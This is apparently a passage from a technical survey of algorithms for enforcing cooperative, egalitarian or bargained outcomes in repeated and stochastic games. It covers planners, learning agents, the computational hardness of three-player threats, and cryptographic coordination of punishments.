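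The asymmetric grid, where each move costs 10, is the only one in which the egalitarian target lowers one player's payoff without raising the pair's total much. In the correlated equilibrium, player 2 hangs back so that both arrive together, for payoffs of 32.1 and 42.1. FolkEgal uses this plan in about nine rounds out of ten. In the rest, player 2 moves aside so that player 1 can reach a nearer goal, for payoffs of 85 and −10. Over all rounds, each player averages 37.2. The Nash bargaining solution on the same edge gives 37.4 and 36.9, so the choice of fairness criterion hardly matters here.

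These results show what FolkEgal computes for five small grids designed by its creators, assuming that both players follow the plan. The comparison also favours FolkEgal because the other methods compute plans for a single round, which can't include threats about the next round. Even so, the correlated-equilibrium method found a Nash equilibrium in all five games, although it reached the egalitarian solution in only one and is known to fail to converge in some other games.

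### When a deviation changes the game for good

FolkEgal's threats depend on every round starting from the same state. If the players instead play one long stochastic game and discount the future, a deviation can leave them in a state where the threat no longer works.

Suppose we add a second state to the example game. If the column player chooses B while the row player chooses A, it walks off with the materials for project A. From then on it earns 3 a round by itself, whatever the row player does, and the row player earns nothing. Refusal no longer hurts it. To keep the column player at (A,A), the row player must make compliance worth at least 3 a round:

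2(1 − δ) + δw ≥ 3,

where w is the promised payoff from the next round on. Even if the promise is project B forever, so that w = 4, this requires δ ≥ 1/2, compared with 0.2 in the original game.

Greater patience doesn't make most of the targets enforceable. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and largest-total targets all give the column player less than 3. Strict alternation gives it 3 on average, but slightly less than 3 when counted from an A round, so it would deviate there. Only the egalitarian rotation, A, B, B, B, is enforceable, provided δ is above about 0.54. The column player's minimax value in the starting state is still 0, because the row player can refuse from the beginning. So in this game, a payoff combination can be feasible and above the threat point but not enforceable, however patient the players are.

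A folk theorem for stochastic games has to exclude such cases. Horner, Sugaya and colleagues (2010) prove one for patient players in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, under conditions on how the game moves between states and what the players can observe. The condition on movement between states holds, for example, if play keeps returning to every state whatever the players do. Murray and Gordon object in *Multi-Robot Negotiation* that such results apply only to players so patient that they don't care which state a deviation leads to, and that this much patience is unrealistic for most practical problems.

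Another approach is to look for a memoryless equilibrium, in which each player's action depends only on the current state. In a repeated game, playing a stage-game equilibrium forever is one. But *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers* points out that finding even one equilibrium can be difficult in a stochastic game. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, cite recent proofs that finding an approximate memoryless equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even when δ = 1/2 and only one player moves at a time.

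Memoryless strategies also miss good outcomes. In *Solving Stochastic Games*, Mac Dermed and Isbell illustrate this with the Breakup Game, in which two players alternately choose whether to stay together or leave. If player 1 leaves, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets −2. If player 2 leaves, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets −1. Staying gives a payoff of 0, and the discount factor is δ = 0.9.

If player 1 is about to leave, player 2 would rather leave first. If player 2 is about to leave, player 1 would rather wait. But if player 1 always waits, player 2 has no reason to leave, and if player 2 never leaves, player 1 does better by leaving. An algorithm that stores one value for each state and picks the best action can cycle through these choices forever.

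Players who remember past play can break the cycle. Player 1 waits for player 2 to leave, but leaves immediately if player 2 stays. The resulting payoffs are 1.8 for player 1 and −0.9 for player 2. A shared lottery can reduce player 2's expected loss. If the lottery signals player 2 to leave with a probability of about 0.19 on each turn, player 1's expected payoff is exactly 1, which is just enough to keep it waiting, and player 2's expected loss falls to 0.5.

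### Planning first, then bargaining

Murray and Gordon's planner keeps a set of possible payoffs for every state, and shrinks all the sets together with a version of the operator from the previous section. Complying must still give player i at least as much as its best deviation, but the value of deviating now depends on the next state as well:

max over player i's actions of [ immediate payoff + δ × expected payoff under punishment in the next state ].

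The next state here is the one the deviation leads to. In the example with the stolen materials, the punishment payoff is 3 after the theft and 0 otherwise.

The players must already know an equilibrium that the planner can use as a punishment to support better ones. It can be a very bad equilibrium, such as refusing forever. To save memory, the planner stores only the farthest payoff it has found in each of a few chosen directions, which Murray and Gordon call witnesses.

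The players then have many equilibria to choose from, and Murray and Gordon let them bargain. In the first phase, the players take turns revealing equilibria they have computed, and the others check each one. In the second, they take turns proposing one of the revealed equilibria or a mixture of them. After each message, there is a small probability that talks break down. If they do, the players fall back on a low-payoff equilibrium they agreed on in advance.

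On the edge from (8,2) to (2,4) in the example game, with refusal as the fallback and a breakdown probability of 0.1, a player accepts an offer worth at least 0.9 times what that player would get by making the next proposal. The row player offers (7.37, 2.21) if it proposes first, and the column player offers (6.63, 2.46) if it does. With a breakdown probability of 0.01, the two offers become (7.04, 2.32) and (6.96, 2.35). As the probability falls, they approach (7, 2.33), the Nash bargaining solution. The protocol has no fairness rule, so this division comes entirely from the players' wish to avoid a breakdown.

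Murray and Gordon tested the method on a simulated robot with two wheels, each controlled by a different player. The players had different lists of landmarks to visit. Either could stop the robot by stopping its own wheel, and this served as both the fallback and the punishment. The game had about 25,000 states and nine combinations of actions. With two witnesses per state, the players found only two selfish routes and tossed a coin between them. With four or more, they found a cooperative route that served both. Planning with 32 witnesses took a few hours on a desktop computer. In a second test, two suppliers delivered parts to an engine factory, and more witnesses again brought the agreement closer to the true Nash point.

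Murray and Gordon's experiments also showed that when one player had limited computing power, the other could get a better deal by revealing only the equilibria that suited it. The protocol approximates the Nash solution for the equilibria that have been revealed, so a player that can't find alternatives itself depends on its partner to reveal them.

### Bounding the error

Storing only a few boundary points can make a payoff set too small. The set then contains too few rewards, so the planner may discard actions that the players could have enforced, which shrinks the sets further. Mac Dermed and Isbell criticise Murray and Gordon's approximation because this error is unbounded and the algorithm may never finish.

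Their own version, from 2009, encloses each set from outside, like the outer polygons of the previous section. The boundaries can only move inwards, and the algorithm stops when no set changes by more than ε₁ in a sweep. After that, each step of play can fall short of its promise by at most ε₁, and the discounted shortfalls add up to at most

ε₁(1 + δ + δ² + …) = ε₁/(1 − δ).

With ε₁ = 0.02 and δ = 0.9, no player can gain more than 0.2 in total by deviating from the resulting plan. Mac Dermed and Isbell also prove that no exact equilibrium improves on the chosen target for one player without making another worse off. The user supplies the rule for choosing the target, such as the Nash or egalitarian solution.

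One test ran the method on a random game with 100 states and two actions per player, using 6, 12, 36 and 120 boundaries per set. It finished fastest with 12. Only the version with 6 ever failed to converge, although the theory requires more than 36. Running time grows in proportion to the number of states, but the method becomes impractical beyond about 15 combinations of actions, which rules out games with more than four players.

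In *A "Pencil-Sharpening" Algorithm for Two Player Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring*, Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov track one payoff pair per state and move these "pivots" clockwise around the sets of equilibrium payoffs. The 2020 paper by Abreu and colleagues combines two ways of updating the payoffs. Where the players strictly prefer to comply, it uses policy iteration, which holds a plan fixed and solves for its long-run payoffs all at once. Where the threat of deviation constrains the plan, it uses value iteration, which moves the payoffs one step at a time. In preliminary simulations, this was much faster than earlier methods.

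### Games in which one player moves at a time

Stronger guarantees are possible if the game has a fixed end and only one player moves in each state. *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2024) studies two-player games of this kind. "Turn-taking" here means that the players move one at a time, not that they take turns getting the outcome they prefer.

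In one example, two players alternately remove one or two matches from a pile. With k matches, the game has about 2k states, because only the number of matches left and the player to move matter. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with k. Earlier algorithms for these equilibria worked through a tree of all histories, so they would be far too slow for a large pile.

In the equilibria that Zhang and colleagues compute, a mediator tells each player what to do when its turn comes. If a player disobeys, it gets no further advice, and the other player punishes it as harshly as possible for the rest of the game. Since only one player acts in each state, the most that player can get by disobeying depends only on the state. The program can calculate this amount by working backwards from the end of the game. It then only has to find the best plan that gives the player whose turn it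 is at least this much in every state the plan reaches.

Like FolkEgal, the algorithm searches over weights on the two players' payoffs. For each state and action, it repeatedly halves the range of weights to find the point on the boundary where the moving player gets exactly the required minimum. It stores every result so that it never computes the same one twice, which keeps the running time polynomial.

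Zhang and colleagues' algorithm is exact when one player can commit to its strategy and the mediator only has to keep the other player obedient. It then finds the best outcome for the committed player, which is far from a fair division. When both players must have a reason to obey, corners of the boundary can lie so close together that finding them exactly is infeasible. The algorithm instead gets within ε of the largest weighted total, in time that grows only with log(1/ε), and each player can gain at most ε by disobeying. An egalitarian agent would also need to search over the weights. These equilibria can also rest on threats that no one would want to carry out, because the punishments may hurt the player who imposes them.

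### Learning the plans and the punishments

All these algorithms need a description of the game's states, but in a video game the states are screen images, and there are far too many to list. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) was an early paper that replaced exact planning with neural networks that learn by trial and error. Its agent is called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT).

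Before it meets a partner, the agent learns two policies by playing against a copy of itself. Training both copies to maximize the sum of their payoffs produces a cooperative policy, and training each to maximize its own payoff produces a selfish one. During the game, the agent follows the cooperative policy and watches its partner. When the partner makes an unexpected move, the agent simulates many continuations of the game, half with that move and half with the cooperative one. It estimates the partner's gain from the move as the average difference in the partner's payoff between the two halves, and adds this to a running total. Once the total exceeds a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for k steps, with k large enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

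Littman and Stone's algorithm uses the same calculation to set the length of a punishment, but here the punishment happens within a single game. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that cooperating is the partner's best response if, in every state, the partner's value from permanent cooperation exceeds its value from permanent selfish play by more than d/δ, where d is its largest one-step gain. In the example game, with (A,A) as the cooperative outcome and refusal as the punishment, this condition gives a threshold of δ = 1/3, the same as for permanent refusal.

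The proof assumes that selfish play is bad for the partner. In the example game, two selfish learners could easily settle on (B,B), the column player's favourite outcome. A row player that switched to (B,B) as a punishment would reward the column player for deviating.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in two games. In Coins, two players collect coins on a five-by-five board. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. The second game is a version of Pong, played from the screen image, in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. They compared amTFT with pure cooperation, pure selfishness and Grim, a strategy they adapted from FolkEgal. Grim switches permanently to selfish play once the partner makes a move that departs from the cooperative policy.

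| | Coins: payoff against itself | Coins: exposure to a selfish partner | Coins: partner's gain from cooperating | Pong: payoff against itself | Pong: exposure to a selfish partner | Pong: partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |

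Exposure is a strategy's payoff against a selfish partner minus a selfish player's payoff against the same partner. The partner's gain is its payoff from always cooperating minus its payoff from always being selfish. This gain was positive only against amTFT.

Grim did no better than selfish play because a cooperative player often has several equally good moves, and Grim treats any move it didn't predict as a betrayal, even one that does it no harm. amTFT reacts only if the partner gains. The comparison is weaker evidence about FolkEgal itself, which punishes in later rounds and wasn't designed to enforce cooperation within a single round.

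Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained new selfish learners in Coins against a fixed partner. The learners took every coin they could when the partner was purely cooperative or purely selfish, but learned to cooperate with amTFT. The same experiment did not work in Pong because training was unstable.

Both test games are symmetric, so maximizing the total payoff also divides it evenly. In the example game, the total is largest at (8,2), the worst efficient outcome for the column player. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest using a different reward in training when another target is more appropriate. Reweighting the two payoffs would not be enough in the example game, because a weighted sum is largest at one end of the efficient edge, except at w = 1/4, where every point on the edge ties. To reach the egalitarian target, the agent could learn a plan for each end and rotate between them, as FolkEgal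 does.

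## Why a third player makes the computation hard

In Littman and Stone's algorithm, each punishment comes from a zero-sum game between one punisher and one deviator. With three players, two of them must jointly punish the third, and how hard that punishment is to compute depends on whether they can coordinate in secret.

Suppose a rival firm joins the example game. In each round, it prepares to compete with either project A or project B. The rival earns 0 if the row and column players together carry out the project it did not prepare for, and 1 otherwise, including when they fail to carry out a project together.

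To keep the rival's payoff low, the partners must pick the same project without letting the rival predict which one. If they could choose between (A,A) and (B,B) with a shared coin toss hidden from the rival, the rival would average 1/2. If each partner tosses a separate coin, they pick different projects half the time, and the rival averages 3/4.

No other pair of independent strategies works better. Let x and y be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose A, and suppose they otherwise choose B, since refusing only helps the rival. The rival gets 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) by preparing for A and 1 − xy by preparing for B. The product of xy and (1 − x)(1 − y) is x(1 − x) × y(1 − y), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller of the two is at most 1/4 and the rival can always get at least 3/4. The standard minimax value assumes that the punishers randomise independently, so the rival's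 minimax value is 3/4.

The two-player method breaks down when a program tries to find such strategies. If the punishers choose their actions i and j with probabilities xᵢ and yⱼ, they have to minimise z subject to

Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ yⱼ u₃(i, j, k) ≤ z for every action k of the third player.

Each term multiplies two unknowns, so the problem is no longer a linear program. Averaging two punishments therefore doesn't always average their effects, as it would in a linear program. For example, averaging "both always choose A" and "both always choose B" has each partner flip an independent coin, so they choose different actions half the time. A program that improved one partner's strategy at a time could also get stuck. If both partners always choose A, the rival earns 1 by preparing for A, and neither partner can reduce that by changing only its own strategy.

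### Punishing a player by colouring a graph

Borgs and colleagues prove that approximating a player's minimax value in a three-player game is NP-hard, so the difficulty isn't specific to this method. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

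The proof uses a problem about graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by links. The problem is to decide whether each node can be given one of three colours so that linked nodes never share a colour. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving it, and it is as hard as any problem in NP.

Given a graph with n nodes, Borgs and colleagues build the following game. Players 1 and 2 each name a node and a colour for it. Player 3 picks one of the two players and guesses which node that player named. Player 3 gets 1 in any of these cases, and 0 otherwise:

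- Players 1 and 2 named the same node with different colours.
- They named linked nodes with the same colour.
- Player 3 guessed correctly.

In the first two cases, the punishers have exposed themselves as not following a valid colouring.

If a valid colouring exists, players 1 and 2 can memorise it, and each can name a random node with its correct colour. Their answers then never conflict, and player 3 guesses correctly with probability 1/n. They can't lower that probability, because each of them must name some node with probability at least 1/n.

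If no valid colouring exists, player 3 can always get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). If a punisher names some node with at least this probability, player 3 guesses that node. Otherwise both punishers name every node with probability at least 2/(3n), so each pair of nodes is named with probability at least 4/(9n²). Drawing a colour for every node from each punisher's strategy gives two complete colourings, which must clash somewhere because otherwise they would be the same valid colouring. The punishers therefore expose themselves with probability at least 4/(9n²). Player 3 can also guess a random node for player 2, which is right with probability 1/n whether or not the punishers are exposed. Together, these chances come to at least 1/n + 1/(3n²) when the graph has four or more nodes.

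Four nodes joined in a square have a valid three-colouring, so player 3's value is 0.25. If every pair of the four nodes is linked, three colours aren't enough, and the value is at least 0.271. An algorithm that could reliably tell such values apart for large graphs would solve the colouring problem. Finding the punishments is just as hard, because the other two players could then estimate the value by working out player 3's best reply.

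With 100 nodes, the gap between the two cases is only 1/30,000, but rougher estimates are also hard to compute. *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues) extends the result to an error of 1/N^c for any positive constant c, where N is the size of the game. It also shows that coarser estimates are possible in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. *Approximating the minmax value of 3-player games within a constant* (Eickmeyer, Hansen and Verbin, 2012) argues that polynomial-time algorithms cannot achieve even a fixed error below about 0.19 when payoffs are 0 or 1. The argument relies on the difficulty of detecting planted cliques, which are groups of mutually linked nodes hidden in an otherwise random graph.

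The difficulty of the computation depends heavily on how many actions the punished player has. According to a talk abstract from Tsinghua University, Hansen and colleagues can approximate the value accurately in time N^O(k) when the punished player has k actions. When there are three players, k = 2 and only two payoffs are possible, they can compute it exactly in linear time. The game with the rival firm is an example of this easy case, but in the colouring game player 3 has 2n actions.

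### Finding an equilibrium without the threat point

The players could find an equilibrium of the repeated game without knowing the threat point, either by repeating a one-shot equilibrium forever or by some cleverer method. But Borgs and colleagues' second theorem shows that finding even an approximate equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is PPAD-hard, whatever the method.

PPAD suits this question better than NP because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the problem is only to find one. The standard problem in PPAD involves a network of one-way arrows, in which each point has at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. There must be one, because the network is finite and the path can't return to an earlier point without an extra arrow into it. But the network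 can have exponentially many points, so following the path one arrow at a time may take exponentially many steps. PPAD contains the search problems that can be translated into this one, including discrete versions of finding a point that a continuous function leaves in place. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would let us solve all of them quickly.

Finding even an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game played once is PPAD-hard. Borgs and colleagues turn any such game into a three-player game by adding a kibitzer, an onlooker who offers advice. In each round, the kibitzer suggests a different action to one of the other players. That player pays the kibitzer whatever they would have gained by following the suggestion. If the suggestion would have made the player worse off, the kibitzer pays them the difference instead. The original payoffs are used only to calculate these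 payments.

In the example game, the kibitzer's best suggestions are as follows.

| Moves | Best suggestion | Kibitzer receives |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | column should play B | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| A, B | row should play B | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| B, A | row should play A | 8 − 0 = 8 |
| B, B | no improvement possible | 0 |
| R, R | no improvement possible | 0 |

The kibitzer's best suggestion earns nothing at (B,B) and (R,R), the two one-shot equilibria, and something everywhere else.

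Repetition doesn't change this. The payoffs in each round add up to zero, and every player can guarantee itself an average of at least 0. The row and column players can do so by playing a best reply to each other, because no suggestion can improve on a best reply. The kibitzer can do so by naming the row player and suggesting an action drawn from the row player's own mixed strategy, which on average changes nothing. All three therefore get exactly 0 in any equilibrium.

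Suppose the row and column players' strategies in some round were not a one-shot equilibrium. The kibitzer could gain in that round by suggesting the best improvement, then copy the row player from then on. No later punishment could take the gain away, because copying guarantees the kibitzer 0, so the strategies would not be an equilibrium of the repeated game. The original players must therefore play a one-shot equilibrium in every round they can reach. In the example game, this rules out project A and every rotation that uses it.

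A two-player game with 100 actions each becomes a three-player game in which the kibitzer has 200, so the conversion takes little computation. Going back from an approximate equilibrium is harder, since the players may be far from a one-shot equilibrium in some rounds. If no player can gain more than ε/8 by deviating from the strategies in the three-player version, a program can simulate about 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or 100 rounds at δ = 0.99, with the kibitzer making its best suggestion each time. In each round, the program checks whether the original players are within ε of a one-shot equilibrium. If they stayed further away throughout, the kibitzer would earn more than the strategies allow. Borgs and colleagues show that each simulation finds a suitable round with a probability of at least 1/2, so two attempts are enough on average. Because this step uses random draws, the theorem rules out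 a polynomial-time method only if PPAD has no fast randomised algorithms.

The theorem applies to games with payoffs of −1, 0 and 1, for any ε that shrinks as a power of the game's size and any 1/(1 − δ) that grows no faster than a power of that size. In the 2010 journal version, Borgs and colleagues say that the three-player repeated problem is just as hard as the two-player one-shot problem.

The players in the game with the kibitzer have nothing to gain from cooperating, so it may seem a strange test of the folk theorem. Borgs and colleagues address this by letting each player reduce everyone else's payoff by a small amount without lowering its own. The minimax values then fall below 0, and the players have something to lose if cooperation ends. But the reduction has to be small compared with ε, because a large one would provide an easy and powerful threat. The construction therefore doesn't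 show how hard it is to find equilibria when the gains from cooperation are large.

Borgs and colleagues also conclude that in some games with three or more players, if everyone uses a no-regret learning procedure, at least one player could probably do better with a different strategy. A no-regret learner adjusts its play so that, over time, it does about as well as it would have done with the best single action in hindsight. Programs can do this efficiently in games with many players. If using such a procedure were always a best reply to everyone else using it, the procedure would be an equilibrium of the repeated game that a computer could find quickly, which the theorem makes unlikely.

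### A coin that only the punishers can see

Punishers who share a secret coin can avoid the products of unknowns. Instead of two separate mixed strategies, they choose one probability p(i, j) for each pair of actions and minimise z subject to

Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i, j) u₃(i, j, k) ≤ z for every action k of the third player.

This is again a linear program. Two punishers with 100 actions each have 10,000 probabilities to choose, but the payoff table is even larger, so solving the program takes polynomial time for any fixed number of players.

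In the colouring game, the shared coin removes the difficulty. The punishers use it to pick a random node, and both name that node with the same colour. Their answers never conflict, so player 3 gets 1/n whether or not the graph has a valid colouring. The shared coin also makes the kibitzer easy to punish. The original players need only a joint lottery in which neither would gain by always playing some fixed action instead, and a linear program can find one. Copying the row player's mixed strategy no longer protects the kibitzer, because its suggestions aren't coordinated with the lottery.

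In *Learning, Enforcement and Equilibria*, Kontogiannis (2015) asks how credible a threat can be if no player can compute it efficiently. He and Paul Spirakis replace the usual threat point with a *correlated threat point*, the payoffs to which the other players can hold each player by coordinating their punishments. If some feasible outcome gives everyone more than these payoffs, a program can find in polynomial time a schedule and punishments that enforce it. If no feasible outcome does, their construction still covers every three-player game, but only some games with more players.

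Kontogiannis calls the results "almost Nash equilibria". The players act independently while they follow the schedule, but they need outside help to coordinate a punishment. He and Spirakis consider this acceptable because they expect the players will never have to carry out the threat. However, the threat deters a player from deviating only if that player expects the punishers to have their coin when they need it.

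How well the punishers can communicate also affects what counts as a fair target. If the rival gets 0.9 in some outcome, its advantage is 0.15 when the partners can only punish independently and 0.4 when they can coordinate. An egalitarian agent would have to give the rival 0.25 more in the first case to provide the same advantage. Once the threat point is known, a linear program can find the egalitarian target for any fixed number of players by choosing the outcome probabilities that maximise the smallest advantage. With independent punishers, though, the threat point may be too hard to compute. Buck, Babyak and colleagues study the same difference between full and partial communication in *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (2024), using a card game in which all but one of the players team up against the last.

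### Agreeing on a secret in public

The punishers may have no way to communicate except through their moves, all of which the deviator can see. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) shows that they can still agree on a secret by using public-key encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message with a player's public key, but only that player has the private key needed to read it.

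Their strategy has three phases:

1. The players repeat a fixed schedule of outcomes until someone deviates.
2. Each punisher generates a pair of keys and announces the public one through its moves, with some actions standing for 0 and the others for 1. One punisher then picks a random number, called the seed, encrypts it with the other punishers' public keys, and sends it to them in the same way.
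3. In each later round, the punishers feed the seed and the round number into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the seed. They use this output as their shared coin and play the coordinated punishment.

If the rival deviated, for instance, the row and column players could send their messages in bits by choosing A for 0 and B for 1. The rival would see every bit but couldn't recover the seed, so it couldn't predict which project they would choose next.

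The proof compares this strategy with an ideal one in which the punishers share a truly random coin, so the deviator can earn no more than its minimax value. Halpern and colleagues first replace the random coin with the pseudorandom function. If this let the deviator earn noticeably more, its earnings could be used to distinguish the function's output from random numbers, which should be impossible. They then let the deviator see the encrypted seed instead of an encrypted zero. If this raised its earnings, they could be used to break the encryption.

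While the punishers exchange messages, the deviator may earn its highest payoff in every round, so the players must be patient. Suppose the exchange takes 4,000 rounds, the deviator can earn 1 more than its minimax value in each, and no player should be able to gain more than 0.1 overall. The deviator can gain up to (1 − δ) × 4,000 from the exchange alone, so δ must be at least 0.999975. To allow for other errors as well, the proof requires a δ of about 0.99999, at which the game lasts about 120,000 rounds on average.

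Halpern and colleagues build the schedule by computing a correlated equilibrium of the stage game and turning it into a rotation. They chose a correlated equilibrium because it is easy to compute and gives everyone at least their minimax value. The same proof works for other schedules that do this, so an agent could use the egalitarian target instead.

These results are compatible with the theorem about the kibitzer, whose proof Halpern and colleagues accept, because the two papers make different assumptions about the players. Borgs and colleagues require a strategy to run in polynomial time but allow a deviator unlimited computing power, which could break any encryption of this kind. Halpern and colleagues limit the deviator to polynomial time as well, and let players remember private information from earlier rounds, such as a secret key. In their view, whether an equilibrium is easy to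 compute matters mainly because players have limited computing power, so the same limits should apply to deviators. That seems right when the players are all ordinary computer programs, although every threat then depends on the encryption.

The guarantee assumes that secure public-key encryption exists, which nobody has proved. It is also asymptotic. In a sequence of ever larger games, no polynomial-time deviation gains more than ε once the games are large enough, but the guarantee doesn't specify how large that is. The number of players and the range of payoffs must stay fixed as the games grow, and everyone must see all the moves.

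### Making the encrypted threat credible

Permanent punishment may hurt the punishers, who would then have a reason to stop. Halpern and colleagues therefore also give a version in which the punishers return to the schedule after a limited number of rounds. The encryption makes it harder than usual to prove that this version's threats are credible. A subgame-perfect equilibrium has to hold after every possible history, including those in which the punishers have already announced their public keys. For any set of public keys, some short program contains the matching private keys. A deviator that switched to this program could predict the whole punishment, even though nobody could find the program in a reasonable time.

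The solution is to use each key for only one punishment. A lucky program can then gain for only a limited time, and the next deviation leads to new keys and a new seed. If a punisher has lost the information it needs, it plays a fixed action until the punishment ends. Deviations during a punishment go unpunished, because the punishment is too short for them to matter to a sufficiently patient player.

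"Short" is relative here, since with the numbers above and three actions per player, the proof's formulas give a punishment of about 120,000 rounds and require a relationship of at least 3.7 million rounds. These figures are only indicative, because the theorem is about large games and its formulas are not meant to be tight. Still, the strategy would be little use to three firms that meet once a month.

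### Which games have easy threats

Approximating the minimax value remains NP-hard even when the three players have the same actions and interchangeable roles. Borgs and colleagues show this by adapting the colouring game so that each player names a node, a colour and the number 1 or 2. The two punishers choose different numbers to show their roles, and the third player gets 1 if the punishers' numbers match. Borgs and colleagues conjecture that finding an equilibrium of a repeated symmetric game is also PPAD-hard, but they couldn't prove it because the kibitzer's role is so different from the others'.

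Threats are also hard to compute in congestion games, where many drivers choose routes through a network and the delay on each road depends on how many use it. The proof takes the problem of deciding whether a logical formula's variables can be set to make it true, and turns it into a congestion game. Each variable becomes a driver, whose choice of route stands for true or false. The drivers' choices delay one chosen victim on every possible route exactly when they make the whole formula true. Borgs and colleagues leave open whether the equilibria of repeated congestion games are hard to find.

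In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others choose each action. If the number of actions is fixed, a program can approximate the threat point to any given accuracy in polynomial time, even with many players. In their 2007 draft, Borgs and colleagues show that rounding the punishers' probabilities to multiples of a small step has little effect on the total for each action. The program then only has to consider how many punishers use each rounded strategy. But one-shot equilibria of these games are also easy to approximate, so the players could repeat one of those instead. Borgs and colleagues ask whether there is a natural class of games with three or more players in which one-shot equilibria are hard to find but threats are easy.

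Halpern and colleagues' method also works for graphical games, in which the players form a network and each player's payoff depends only on its own and its neighbours' actions. A full payoff table for 1,000 players with two actions each would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, but a graphical game needs only a small table for each player. If nobody has more than four neighbours, at most four players have to coordinate a punishment, however large the network.

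## Enforcing a target when payoffs or intentions are hidden

Most of the algorithms so far start from a known payoff table and punish deviations that everyone can see. Two agents that meet for the first time may not know the payoffs. And if their agreement calls for random moves, a player can break it without making any single move that reveals the violation.

### Learning the game together

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, treat the choice of a learning program as a move in a game between designers. Separately designed agents need not use the same learning rule, so the programs themselves should form an equilibrium, meaning that no designer should gain by switching programs, whatever the payoffs turn out to be.

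The definition also requires speed. Let k be the number of actions per player, ε the largest shortfall or gain we ignore, and p the acceptable probability of failure. Within a number of rounds polynomial in k, 1/ε and 1/p, players who keep to their programs must average nearly what they would get in some equilibrium of the stage game, and a player who abandons its program must no longer gain from doing so.

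The players begin without knowing any payoffs, but after each round both see the moves and what each player received. Each player has k actions. The row player repeats each of its actions k times while the column player cycles through its own, so they visit all k² cells of the payoff table in k² rounds. They then use a shared rule to pick a stage-game equilibrium and play it in every later round.

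In the example game, this equilibrium could be perpetual refusal, but the same threats can support a better target. If the players switch to the egalitarian rotation after exploring, they earn 10 and 9 points in the nine exploratory rounds, compared with 31.5 each under the rotation. These one-time losses of 21.5 and 22.5 points matter less as play continues, and both players' average payoffs are within 0.01 of 3.5 after about 2,250 rounds.

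Brafman and Tennenholtz also describe a version that aims for the largest total and uses side payments. In their proof sketch, the player with more to gain pays its partner half of the joint gain. In the example game this payment is 5, which leaves the players with 3 and 7. The rule fails, for example, when the efficient outcome puts one player 2 above its minimax value and the other 1 below, because the second player receives only 0.5 and still loses. Paying half the difference between the players' advantages over their minimax values always works, and it gives (5,5) in the example game.

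### Punishing before the payoffs are known

A player might deviate from the protocol during exploration, before its partner knows how to punish it. The partner then assumes that every cell of the payoff table it has not seen gives the deviator the lowest possible payoff, computes its attack strategy on that assumption, and corrects the table whenever it sees a new cell.

Suppose the column player deviates in the first round of the example game by choosing B against A, and gets 3. The row player now knows that A is a poor punishment, while B and R both look harsh. If the row player tries B, the column player can get 4 once. After that, only R looks harsh, and the row player refuses forever. The column player can delay the discovery by avoiding B, but it earns nothing while it waits, so its total is at most 7 points.

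The general proof works the same way. In any round, the deviator can expect more than its minimax value only if play might reach a cell the punisher has not seen, and there are only k² cells. The proof's bound is polynomial, growing roughly as k¹⁶/ε⁷, but for three actions, payoffs up to 8 and ε = 0.1, it comes to about 10²⁸ rounds. That is too large to be much help in estimating how long a punishment takes in practice.

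### When a player cannot see its partner's payoffs

The guarantee fails if players see each other's moves but only their own payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove this with two games that look identical to the row player:

| | Game 1: Left | Game 1: Right | Game 2: Left | Game 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

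The only equilibrium of game 1 gives (1, 500), and the only equilibrium of game 2 gives (6, 9). Programs that meet the definition must therefore play Bottom and Right most of the time in game 1, and Top and Left most of the time in game 2. But in game 2, a column player that behaves as though it were in game 1 gets 10 instead of 9. The row player can't tell that it isn't in game 1, so its payoff falls from 6 to 1.

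Fair targets have the same weakness, since a player with an egalitarian partner can gain by understating its own payoffs.

In games where both players always receive the same payoff, neither has a reason to deceive the other. The players can choose actions at random until they have probably tried every combination, and then each repeats the action it used when the best payoff first appeared. Both remember the same round, so they repeat the best combination they found even if neither sees the other's moves. With three actions each, 58 random rounds are enough to cover all nine combinations with 99% probability.

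### Learning an egalitarian target from noisy payoffs

So far, each cell's payoffs have been fixed. If payoffs vary at random, the players have to visit each cell many times to estimate its average, and they lose more while exploring. Regret measures this loss as the total by which a player's payoffs fall short of a benchmark, which here is the egalitarian target played from the first round.

A simple learner explores for a while and then commits to the target it computes from its estimates. In the example game, each pass through the nine cells costs a player about 22 points. If a single observation is typically off by about one point, the estimates after n passes are off by about 1/√n, and the chosen target can fall short by a similar amount in every later round. Over T rounds, the regret is roughly

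22n + T/√n.

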